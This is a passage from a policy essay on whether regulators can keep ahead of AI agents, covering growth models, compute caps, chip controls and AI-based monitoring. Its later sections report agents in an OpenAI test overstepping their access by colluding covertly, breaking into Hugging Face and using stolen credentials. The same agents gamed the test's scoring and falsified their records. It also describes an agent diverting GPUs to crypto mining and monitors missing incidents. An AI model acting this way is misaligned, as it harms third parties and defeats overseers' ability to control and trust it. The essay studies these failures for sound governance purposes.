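Firms may generally use any tool the law doesn't forbid, but a regulator needs legal authority to demand data or act on it. Rathi told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that AI tools giving general financial information, rather than individual recommendations, fall outside regulation. Better software wouldn't give the FCA authority over those tools, and Rathi said that moving the boundary was a question for society and Parliament.

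A sanction also has to survive an appeal. If an AI system flags a trader, the regulator must be able to show the trader the evidence and explain the decision to a tribunal, so it can't act on a score alone. The UK's competition regulator uses AI to find suspicious patterns in bids for public contracts, but stresses that the technology supplements its legal and economic analysis, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI* (2026). These duties slow enforcement, but they also prevent wrongful sanctions, which would weaken deterrence.

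Finally, public bodies face more scrutiny for their mistakes than private firms do. A bank that abandons a bad pilot writes off the cost, and few outsiders hear of it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically issued welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, ended in refunds, a court settlement and a royal commission, which in 2023 condemned it as neither fair nor legal. Adopting a tool late rarely leads to an inquiry unless something goes badly wrong in the meantime, so officials have good reason to wait for a proven one, even though the harm from waiting may be larger.

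### How quickly a lead disappears

A simple model shows how much a slower rate of improvement matters. Let the enforcer start with R₀ times the agents' strength, where strength means what each side brings to a contest, the E and A of the contest success function. If the agents' strength doubles every T_A months and the enforcer's every T_E months, the lead after t months is

$$R(t) = R_0 \times 2^{\,t/T_E \,-\, t/T_A}$$

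Setting R(t) to 1 and solving for t gives the time until the two sides are equal:

$$t^* = \frac{\log_2 R_0}{1/T_A - 1/T_E}$$

Suppose the enforcer starts at 16 and doubles every 12 months, while agents start at 1 and double every 4 months. After 12 months, the enforcer is at 32 and agents are at 8, so the lead has fallen from sixteenfold to fourfold. After 24 months, both are at 64. The formula gives the same answer. A sixteenfold lead is four doublings and shrinks by 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6 of a doubling each month, so it disappears in 4 ÷ 1/6 = 24 months.

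| Starting lead | Agents double every | Enforcer doubles every | Lead gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 32 | 4 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 16 | 3 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 16 | 6.5 months | 12 months | about 57 months |
| 16 | 8 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| 16 | 4 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| 16 | 4 months | 4 months | never |

Doubling the initial lead gains only six months. Halving the agents' growth rate gains six years, because it leaves them growing only slightly faster than the enforcer. When the two rates are close, small changes in either one greatly change the result, so any forecast from such a model is fragile.

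Deterrence can fail before or after the two sides reach equal strength, depending on how much agents gain from a breach. In the earlier example with a sanction of 300, a gain of 100 and certain detection, the enforcer needed only half the agents' strength when m was 1. At these growth rates, agents would keep obeying until month 30. When the gain was 270, the enforcer needed nine times the agents' strength, and a sixteenfold lead shrinks to ninefold in about five months. Enforcement could therefore fail on the most tempting breaches while the enforcer was still much stronger.

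The acquisition lag may instead be a fixed delay, with the enforcer always using the technology that agents used D months earlier. Its tools are weaker than theirs by a constant factor of 2^(D/T_A). If the delay is 12 months and agents' capability doubles every 4 months (T_A = 4), the factor is 8. An enforcer that would be 16 times as strong as the agents with equal tools, because of its size and legal position, would stay twice as strong indefinitely. With a delay of 24 months, the factor is 64, and the same enforcer would always be a quarter as strong as the agents. Regulators can therefore adopt technology later than firms do and still stay ahead, as long as the delay is short and doesn't grow.

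### What the measured doubling times measure

The figure of four months for agents is close to recent measurements of a related quantity. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter version, which requires success 80% of the time.

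METR's tasks have since become too short for the best models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in a March 2026 evaluation, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. The published figures can't show whether the pace continued in the second half of the year.

Even a perfect measurement of task length wouldn't determine T_A. METR's tasks have no opponent, whereas an agent evading a monitor faces one that may change its methods. The ability to evade also doesn't rise steadily with task length. If a breach takes eight hours of unsupervised work, an agent whose horizon grows from six hours to twelve may become able to commit it, but the same growth doesn't help an agent with no connection to the target. The 50% success threshold also has little meaning here, because an agent trying to seize a monitoring system may need to succeed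 only once, while one hiding a long fraud has to avoid mistakes for months.

An enforcer can also run the same models. If both sides improve their tools together, task length may double many times without changing the ratio of E to A. How well AI overseers work is a separate question, but the pacing problem depends mainly on how long the enforcer takes to adopt each new model. METR's figures show how far the enforcer might fall behind with each month of delay. The enforcer's 12-month adoption time in the example is an assumption.

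### From the flash crash to the Consolidated Audit Trail

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points. Much of the trading was automated and spread over many venues, and regulators had no single database for following an order from one venue to another. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their reconstruction on 30 September, nearly five months later.

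The SEC's remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order, change and trade in US shares and options. It took fourteen years to complete.

| Date | Step | Months after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | SEC proposes the rule | under 1 |
| July 2012 | SEC adopts it | 26 |
| November 2016 | SEC approves the exchanges' detailed plan | 78 |
| November 2018 | Exchanges begin reporting, a year late | 102 |
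| June 2020 | Large brokers begin reporting | 121 |
| May 2024 | Full reporting of customer information begins | 168 |

Making the rules took the first 78 months, and building the system took the other 90. The exchanges had to agree on a design, dismissed their first contractor in 2019, and argued with brokers over who should pay. Critics also objected to storing the personal details of millions of investors in one database. In February 2025, less than a year after the last step, the SEC exempted firms from reporting individuals' names, addresses and years of birth.

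Regulators took longer to understand the crash than their first report, in 2010, suggested. That report didn't mention Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. British police arrested him in April 2015, and US prosecutors accused him of placing large orders that he meant to cancel and of contributing to the crash. He later pleaded guilty.

With agents doubling every four months, fourteen years would be 42 doublings, far more than the growth model can sensibly describe. The audit trail is also an extreme case, because it required rival exchanges and thousands of brokers to report in one format. A regulator that buys a monitoring program for data it already holds should be much quicker. But tracing AI agents across several companies' systems would require similar coordination.

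### Where regulators stood at the end of 2026

The FCA plans to catch up by becoming an "agentic regulator". Rusu (2026), its chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented the plan in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. According to Greenberg Traurig, one set of AI tools will help oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms due to come under the FCA's anti-money-laundering supervision from 2028. Another tool, the "market first responder agent", will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions. Rathi said in June that the FCA receives a billion rows of data a day and wants to tackle market abuse faster.

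The workload explains part of the urgency. The FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, and the transfer would bring the total to roughly 95,500 if none overlapped. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) argues that extra staff alone can't cover the increase. The handover begins in autumn 2028 and should finish around 2030. In the growth model's first example, a sixteenfold lead would already be gone by the time the handover began.

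These tools will monitor firms, so they may catch an AI agent only if its conduct shows up in the firms' data. A first responder that reads transaction reports might detect an agent that manipulates prices through ordinary trades, but it is less likely to detect one that misleads customers in private conversations. The FCA is also extending its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). These reports would give it evidence that doesn't appear in trading data, but only about incidents that firms notice.

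The FCA has so far relied mainly on existing rules. In July, its executive director Sheldon Mills described the situation as "an arms race" and said the regulator would need greater authority, as PYMNTS reported in *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). By October, Rathi was telling members of Parliament that the FCA wasn't yet asking for new powers. In late November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of companies that plan to offer agents in financial services. Firms and their senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build or buy it, and must show that they can control its risks in real time, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

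The EU has adopted legal powers over AI before acquiring all the means to use them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before AI agents were common, and it entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Since August 2026, however, the AI Office has been able to ask providers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it also has extensive investigative powers, including access to documents and, under certain conditions, source code. Physical coercion still requires help from national authorities.

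Recent incidents have tested the limits of these powers. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported that models had reached real companies' systems during security tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office's powers extend to models that a company is still testing, because the Act mostly regulates products on the market (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission maintains that duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply from the start of a model's main training run. It has sent its first formal requests for information, but also admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May. Without such reports, the regulator may not learn of a breach in the first place, and so cannot respond by recalling the model.

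The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and only some of them work on enforcement. The rest include economists, policy analysts and people who promote AI. Gardhouse and colleagues compare this with METR, which employs 30 people to work almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for such models wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. Headcount is a crude measure, since one good engineer with access to a model may find more problems than ten people reading company reports, but the Office's low pay makes such engineers hard to hire.

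US bank regulators have left much of the governance of AI agents to the banks. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued joint guidance on managing model risk, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. Joshi and colleagues note that each bank remains responsible for governing the excluded systems. This avoids fixing a standard too early, which is Collingridge's worry, but it leaves examiners without a common test of whether a bank's controls on its agents are good enough.

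### Is the lag inevitable?

Some regulators have moved quickly. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through the chatbot. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later with new privacy notices and controls. The authority already had the legal power and could see the service, so it needed little else before it could act. Rathi makes a similar point about Buy Now Pay Later, where the FCA intervened before the six years had passed.

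On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved a rule under which exchanges would pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% in five minutes. Exchanges could apply the rule using prices they already had, without knowing who was trading or why. The audit trail, which regulators needed to answer those harder questions, took fourteen years.

Such pre-set triggers deal with part of the pacing problem, because legislators or regulators make the decision before the emergency. The AI Act, for example, places additional duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, so legislators don't have to debate each new model. A developer must notify the AI Office when it expects to cross the threshold.

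But a trigger works only if the people who set it guessed correctly when it would be needed. US exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers on 6 May 2010, but the first was set at a fall of 10% and the Dow fell by a little over 9%, so trading wasn't halted. For AI agents, Gardhouse and colleagues object that the danger depends on tools, permissions and surroundings, which can change without any new training. An emergency stop has the same weakness, because someone has to specify in advance which events should set it off. Triggers suit breaches that people can foresee and measure, but a capable agent has reason to look for breaches that people haven't foreseen or can't measure.

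Regulators therefore don't always have to be late. Broad definitions and existing powers can shorten the lag in making rules, and a chokepoint or an easy check can reduce how much technology an enforcer needs. The lag is hardest to avoid where detection depends on new data from many companies or on scarce expertise. An agent also has the best chance of hiding a breach in these cases.

### Slowing the developers instead

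Developers could slow down if enforcers can't keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, proposing outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea of slowing down, as Soares reports, while a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

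The growth model suggests that a lasting slowdown in agents' improvement extends the enforcer's lead much more than a short pause does. In the earlier example, a sixteenfold lead lasts 24 months. If agents stop improving for n months and the enforcer doesn't, the enforcer gains n/12 of a doubling. When agents resume, the enforcer loses a doubling every six months, so the added lead takes n/2 months to disappear. A pause of n months therefore delays equality by 1.5n months, and a two-week pause delays it by three weeks. If agents' doubling time instead rises permanently from 4 months to 8, the lead lasts 96 months.

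The laboratories' own pauses in 2026 were short or limited to particular work. OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic reported pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause on work that lets its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

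These decisions show that developers can stop when they see a reason to, but they are weaker evidence that developers will slow down for years while competitors might not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Each developer gains from a general slowdown but may gain more by ignoring it while others comply. A lasting slowdown would therefore need its own enforcement, most likely through limits on computing power.

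Slower progress at the AI frontier would also help only if enforcers kept improving in the meantime. In December 2026, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority was still building the data platform it needs before it can make much use of AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU anti-money laundering authority explores wider use of AI to strengthen supervision* (2026). For an enforcer at that stage, the extra time would be most useful for finishing the platform, hiring the people to run it and testing what it can detect.

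## Capping the resources agents can command

A resource cap is an enforced limit on the resources an agent may command. If agents can't get stronger, the enforcer can keep its lead without improving. Suppose the enforcer has 4 units of effort and no agent can bring more than 1. With m = 1, the enforcer's chance of winning a contest stays at 0.80 for as long as the cap holds, even if it never replaces its software.

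Someone has to enforce a cap on agents' resources, so the cap helps only if breaches of it are easier to catch than the violations it is meant to prevent. That is often plausible. For example, a data centre that draws as much electricity as a town is easier to detect than a single misleading sentence from an agent to a customer.

Caps can also weaken deterrence, because an agent can lose only what it has. If a cap holds the agent's whole budget to 200 in the original example, the expected loss falls from 120 to 80, which is less than the gain of 100, so the agent disobeys. To deter the agent, the cap must also have some other effect, such as shrinking the gain or making the sanction harder to resist. If every sanction goes ahead, the expected loss rises to 100, which is just enough to deter the agent.

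### What an enforcer can cap

| Resource | Who can impose the cap | When it applies | Signs of a breach | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Governments, alone or by treaty | Before the model exists | Chip purchases, electricity use, a model too good for its declared training | Rules out the largest models, even for harmless uses |
| Computing power in use | Cloud provider or operator | While the agent runs | Usage meters and bills | Worse answers to hard problems |
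| Money | Bank or payment platform | At each payment | Many small payments to one recipient | Delays to large, honest purchases |
| Permissions | Operator, and the owner of each system | At each request | Log entries outside the agent's role | More waiting for human approval |
| Network access | Operator or data centre | At the network boundary | Traffic to unapproved addresses | No live research or outside tools |
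| Running time | Operator or cloud provider | At a set time or number of steps | A process still running after its deadline | Long projects stop half-finished |
| Number of copies | Developer or cloud provider | When a copy starts | More copies than the register shows | Less work in parallel |

A cap on training compute needs checking only once per model, and few organisations can afford the largest training runs. But it doesn't limit how many copies of the finished model people run, or for how long. Caps on money and permissions apply to what an agent is doing now, so an enforcer can tighten them for one agent and leave the rest alone. However, every bank and system owner that deals with agents must constantly check that they stay within these caps.

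Caps burden honest users least when ordinary work rarely reaches them. An agent that orders office supplies doesn't need a million dollars or a thousand copies of itself. Limiting running time burdens honest users more, because people value agents largely for finishing long jobs unattended, and a cap tight enough to stop a long fraud would also interrupt legitimate work such as a long audit.

### Compute thresholds in law

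Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. Some laws already use it to trigger duties, but a developer that accepts the duties may train as large a model as it likes. Above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act additionally requires providers to test the model against deliberate attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model isn't risky enough to need these additional duties. The European Commission can also apply them to a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

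California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework and explain how they apply it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A training run of this size probably costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a developer with much to gain. A US executive order of October 2023 also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

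Such thresholds would still help anyone who later wanted to impose a real cap, because developers have to track the compute they use for training and the regulator learns who is training the largest models. To enforce a cap, the regulator would also need legal authority to stop a training run that exceeds it and a way to find developers who don't report.

### Treaties that would limit training

A cap in one country gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, which is the argument for a treaty. Miotti and Wasil proposed one in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under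 this agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

The limit is strict enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit. People could keep using existing models that are judged safe.

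The 16-chip limit would give inspectors time to find hidden clusters, even if they missed many at first, before any one cluster finished a forbidden run. If each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum, 16 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵. A cluster just under the limit would therefore need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Clusters could finish sooner by working together over the internet, although slow connections make this less efficient.

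The institute admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. An enforcer would also have to do much more under the draft than under current law. Inspectors would need to know where nearly all the world's advanced chips are, and each side would need to trust what the inspectors found in the other's data centres.

### Controls built into chips

Some of the inspectors' checks can be built into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, describes two designs. With offline licensing, a chip works only for a set amount of use and then needs a new licence from the regulator or manufacturer. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small, pre-approved group of other chips, so a buyer can't combine thousands of them to train a large model.

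If chips need a licence that expires by itself, a regulator can stop an offender's machines by refusing to issue a new one. Without such licences, the regulator normally has to find the machines and get someone to switch them off. Expiring licences therefore make a sanction more likely to go ahead, even when nobody knows where the chips are. But a failure at the licensing office could stop a hospital's computers, and a system able to stop every chip would be valuable to anyone who could seize it.

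Other designs leave the chip running but make its use easier to check. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would test whether snapshots from a sample of chips matched it. Sampling keeps the number of chips to check manageable, but inspectors need a complete list of chips to pick from. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who pick 300 at random have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used for that run.

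The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, had the narrower aim of making exported advanced chips report their location. Nvidia responded to such proposals in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, arguing that a built-in control would give hackers something to attack. Chips already sold have no such controls and will stay useful for years. A government that holds the chips also has time to take them apart, so tamper-proofing may only delay it.

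### Limiting agency instead of resources

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, instead propose capping a system's agency, which they treat as separate from its intelligence. They divide agency into three dimensions, and a very intelligent system could score low on all of them. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from task to task, independent operation is how far it proceeds without checking with a human, and goal persistence is how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

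They would measure each dimension with a linear probe, a simple statistical test that reads a property from the numbers inside a model as it works. An "agency slider" then sets a target between −1 and 1 for that dimension. If the probe's reading is off target, a controller adjusts the model's internal state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the internal state at one layer of the model, v is the direction in which that state moves as the trait gets stronger, and α is the size of the push. An α of 1 would shift the probe's score by one standard deviation. The method comes from Chen and colleagues, who used such sliders to change a chatbot's estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

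Regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, or ban systems whose readings exceed a ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have high persistence, for reliability, but low rigidity and independence, while a research assistant could have more independence.

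Unlike a compute cap, which makes a model worse at everything, a limit on agency could leave its knowledge intact. But the sliders are still a hypothesis, which Boddy and Joseph say needs testing across different agents and uses. Nobody has shown that a probe trained on short scenarios can measure persistence over a week's work. Boddy and Joseph expect a deceptive agent to find internal readings harder to fake than outputs. But if developers train models until the probe gives a low score, they may end up with models that score low and still persist.

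Only someone with access to a model's internals can install or check a slider, so sliders suit a regulator dealing with a few cooperative developers. They don't help once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public, because anyone can run a copy without the slider.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A fixed compute cap gets looser every year, because developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a cap of C operations permits

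$$C_{\text{effective}} = C \times g^{\,t}$$

after t years, measured by what the same number of operations could have achieved at the start. With threefold growth, three years give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the effective compute. To hold effective compute steady, the enforcer must divide the cap by g every year.

Estimates of g differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei guessed that the gain had reached about fourfold a year. The table applies these figures to a cap that starts at 10²⁴ operations.

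| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute after 3 years under a fixed cap | Yearly cut needed | Cap after 3 years of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving in 14 months | 1.8× | 6× | 45% | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Halving in 8 months | 2.8× | 23× | 65% | 4.4 × 10²² |
| Threefold a year | 3× | 27× | 67% | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 64× | 75% | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Halving in 5 months | 5.3× | 147× | 81% | 6.8 × 10²¹ |

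Even the average efficiency gain may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the innovations behind these gains on small models and could account for less than a tenfold improvement, whereas the earlier work implied a 22,000-fold improvement over the whole period. The paper concluded that most of the rest came from changes that help mainly at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, efficiency grows more slowly for small models, and a low cap would weaken more slowly than the table suggests. Progress would also come in jumps, so a cap that falls on a fixed schedule could be too strict for years and then suddenly too loose.

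Lowering the cap as efficiency improves would be hard for the enforcer. It would have to measure efficiency even though developers keep their best methods secret, and every year it would have to withdraw permissions from companies that built their businesses on them. The cap would also eventually reach ordinary equipment. A single gaming graphics card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If efficiency triples each year and the cap falls to match, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ operations reaches that level in a little over five years. The enforcer would then have to watch millions of owners instead of a few dozen data centres.

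The 16-chip clusters in the draft treaty have the same problem. If training efficiency tripled every year, a forbidden run that would take a hidden cluster four years today would take about 54 days three years from now. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research into more efficient training. But ideas are much harder to track than chips, and a ban on publishing them would hamper plenty of harmless work.

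An imperfect cap may still be worth having. If agents' strength followed effective compute and doubled every eight months, a sixteenfold lead would last 32 months even if the enforcer did not grow. The cap would delay the point at which agents catch up, but the enforcer would still have to grow to stay ahead.

### Pooling and the Hugging Face incident

A cap on each agent doesn't limit the resources that agents can combine. An enforcer with 4 units has a 0.80 chance of winning against one agent with 1 unit, but if ten such agents combine against it, its chance falls to 4/14, or about 0.29, even though every agent is within its cap.

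In July 2026, agents combined during an OpenAI security test that required each one to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents without direct internet access and meant them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

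Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the program worked. They believed it would check their records for signs of cheating, though OpenAI had included no such check, so some of them worked on falsifying the records. METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The threat of detection pushed these agents towards attacking the enforcer, which is a move in Hurwicz's true game.

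The agents attacking Hugging Face went from a first foothold in its systems to administrative control over several parts of them in under 13 hours, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They did not find the general method of cheating they were looking for, at least in the period METR studied.

Agents got around the limits on running time by pooling their resources. An agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Boddy and Joseph propose a ceiling on each agent's persistence. This might have made the first agent give up sooner, but it might not have stopped the project, because the newer agent was pursuing the same goal.

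Agents near the end of their budgets were also useful to the group because they had little left to lose. Coordinators had other agents recruit them for experiments that could end the recruits' runs and ruin their chance of passing the test. A strict time limit can therefore produce a steady supply of agents that sanctions barely deter.

Few agents refused to join the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, and over 90% joined. Its report describes one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious, and another that avoided deleting or restarting anything but otherwise carried on. A War on the Rocks commentary also mentions refusals. The difference between 1,200 and 700 is not the number of refusals, because many of the other 500 agents weren't active on the board when the attack took over. A few agents considered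 alerting a human, but none did.

These findings have some weak points. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, using one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. METR could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, so its counts of messages and participants are fairly reliable, but its account of the agents' motives is less reliable.

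An aggregate cap is the natural response to pooling. US banks have long had to add up each person's cash transactions for the day and report totals over $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime. A cap on agents could likewise apply to everything one operator runs, or to all copies of one model. OpenAI is building tools that can stop every test run of a given type at once. Stopping many agents at once seems to have worked in July, though by accident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators, and the attack soon faded. METR doesn't know why they stopped, and thinks the lack of useful results also contributed.

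To apply an aggregate cap, the enforcer has to recognise that separate agents are working together. This took OpenAI months, even though it owned the agents, the computers and the records. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. In late June, a security alert led staff to the message board the agents were then using, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared service that carried the messages. It rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. Recognising coordination would be harder with agents from several companies, because no single body would have all the records.

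Identity requirements would make it easier to see who was cooperating. Many of OpenAI's test agents had used one shared credential, which makes it hard to tell which agent did what. OpenAI removed the credential in July. The agents had the same difficulty when one accidentally impersonated another, and at least 19 of them began to publish cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages. A key shows only that two messages have the same author, so an enforcer would also have to tie each key to an operator and stop agents from creating new keys at will.

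OpenAI also found a remedy that doesn't depend on caps. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the software and instructions from its coding product cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. That is a large effect for instructions that carry no penalty, but it may be less reliable when other agents encourage an agent to attack.

### Resources from outside the cap

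Agents can also get resources that the cap doesn't count, by earning, borrowing or taking them. In 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office as part of Project Vend. The first trial lost money, and a second later that year did better. Anthropic had permitted the business and could see its accounts, so Claude wasn't evading a cap. But an agent that can make a profit can buy computing power, so a limit on its starting money won't restrict its spending for long unless it also covers what the agent earns.

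The documented cases of agents taking resources without permission are more worrying. During the July incident, agents broke into a program that another company's customer was running on rented cloud servers, and used it as a base with better internet access. They stored files in a stranger's account on a different service, using login details exposed online. They also found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. OpenAI had limited network access on the agents' own machines, but concluded that this "proved insufficient" when agents could reach other systems with their own connections.

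*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to Alibaba, describes another case, in which an agent in training diverted graphics processors inside the developer's own system to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to. The computing power stayed within the developer's limit, and only its use changed. A cap on the number of chips would not have caught this, but the company's security monitoring detected the unusual traffic.

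Borrowing is harder to document, because a person who lends an agent an account may never know that anything went wrong. One of the agents in July proposed on the message board emailing a researcher, from an account it had no right to use, to ask for access to a private dataset. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

The usual way to limit what agents can acquire is to have sellers check buyers' identities. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running without permission. The models of early 2025 could often rent servers in the test environment but struggled with the identity checks that real providers use. Those models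 are several generations old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

These checks work only if almost every seller cooperates. If nine cloud providers verify their customers and the tenth doesn't, agents can rent from the tenth, so its standards largely determine how well the cap works. The enforcer needs the power to punish careless providers or cut off their supply of chips. It also has to decide how much inconvenience to impose on small firms and private customers, who would have to prove who they are before renting a server, even for an afternoon.

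Stolen accounts pass even a strict identity check because they belong to real customers the seller has already approved. The theft shows up as a change in how the account behaves, which the account's owner or host is best placed to notice. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, which had set the limits on those agents, received the alert that started its investigation three days later.

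## Using AI systems to enforce rules on AI agents

Agents can find ways around resource caps, so an enforcer also has to become stronger. The obvious way is to use the same kind of AI that the agents run on. This preserves the enforcer's lead only if a better model helps the agent no more than it helps the overseer, meaning the AI system or person that checks the agent's conduct.

### What AI can do at each stage

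AI is well suited to monitoring agents as they act because it can read every request an agent makes and block forbidden ones before they take effect. After its models reached real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the same kinds of behaviour, and the monitors that block actions live caught it reliably. But Anthropic already knew what to look for, so this is weak evidence that the monitors would catch breaches nobody has thought of.

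AI can also read far more records than people can. In the same investigation, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. That search relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap only while collecting records for METR.

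AI can investigate other AI systems by forming suspicions and testing them. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that looks for hidden behaviour in a model by chatting with it, searching its training data and examining its internal workings. In one case, the agent suspected that a model recommended bottled water too often and confirmed this by asking it more questions. A second agent tests models before release by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel, each meant to provoke bad behaviour.

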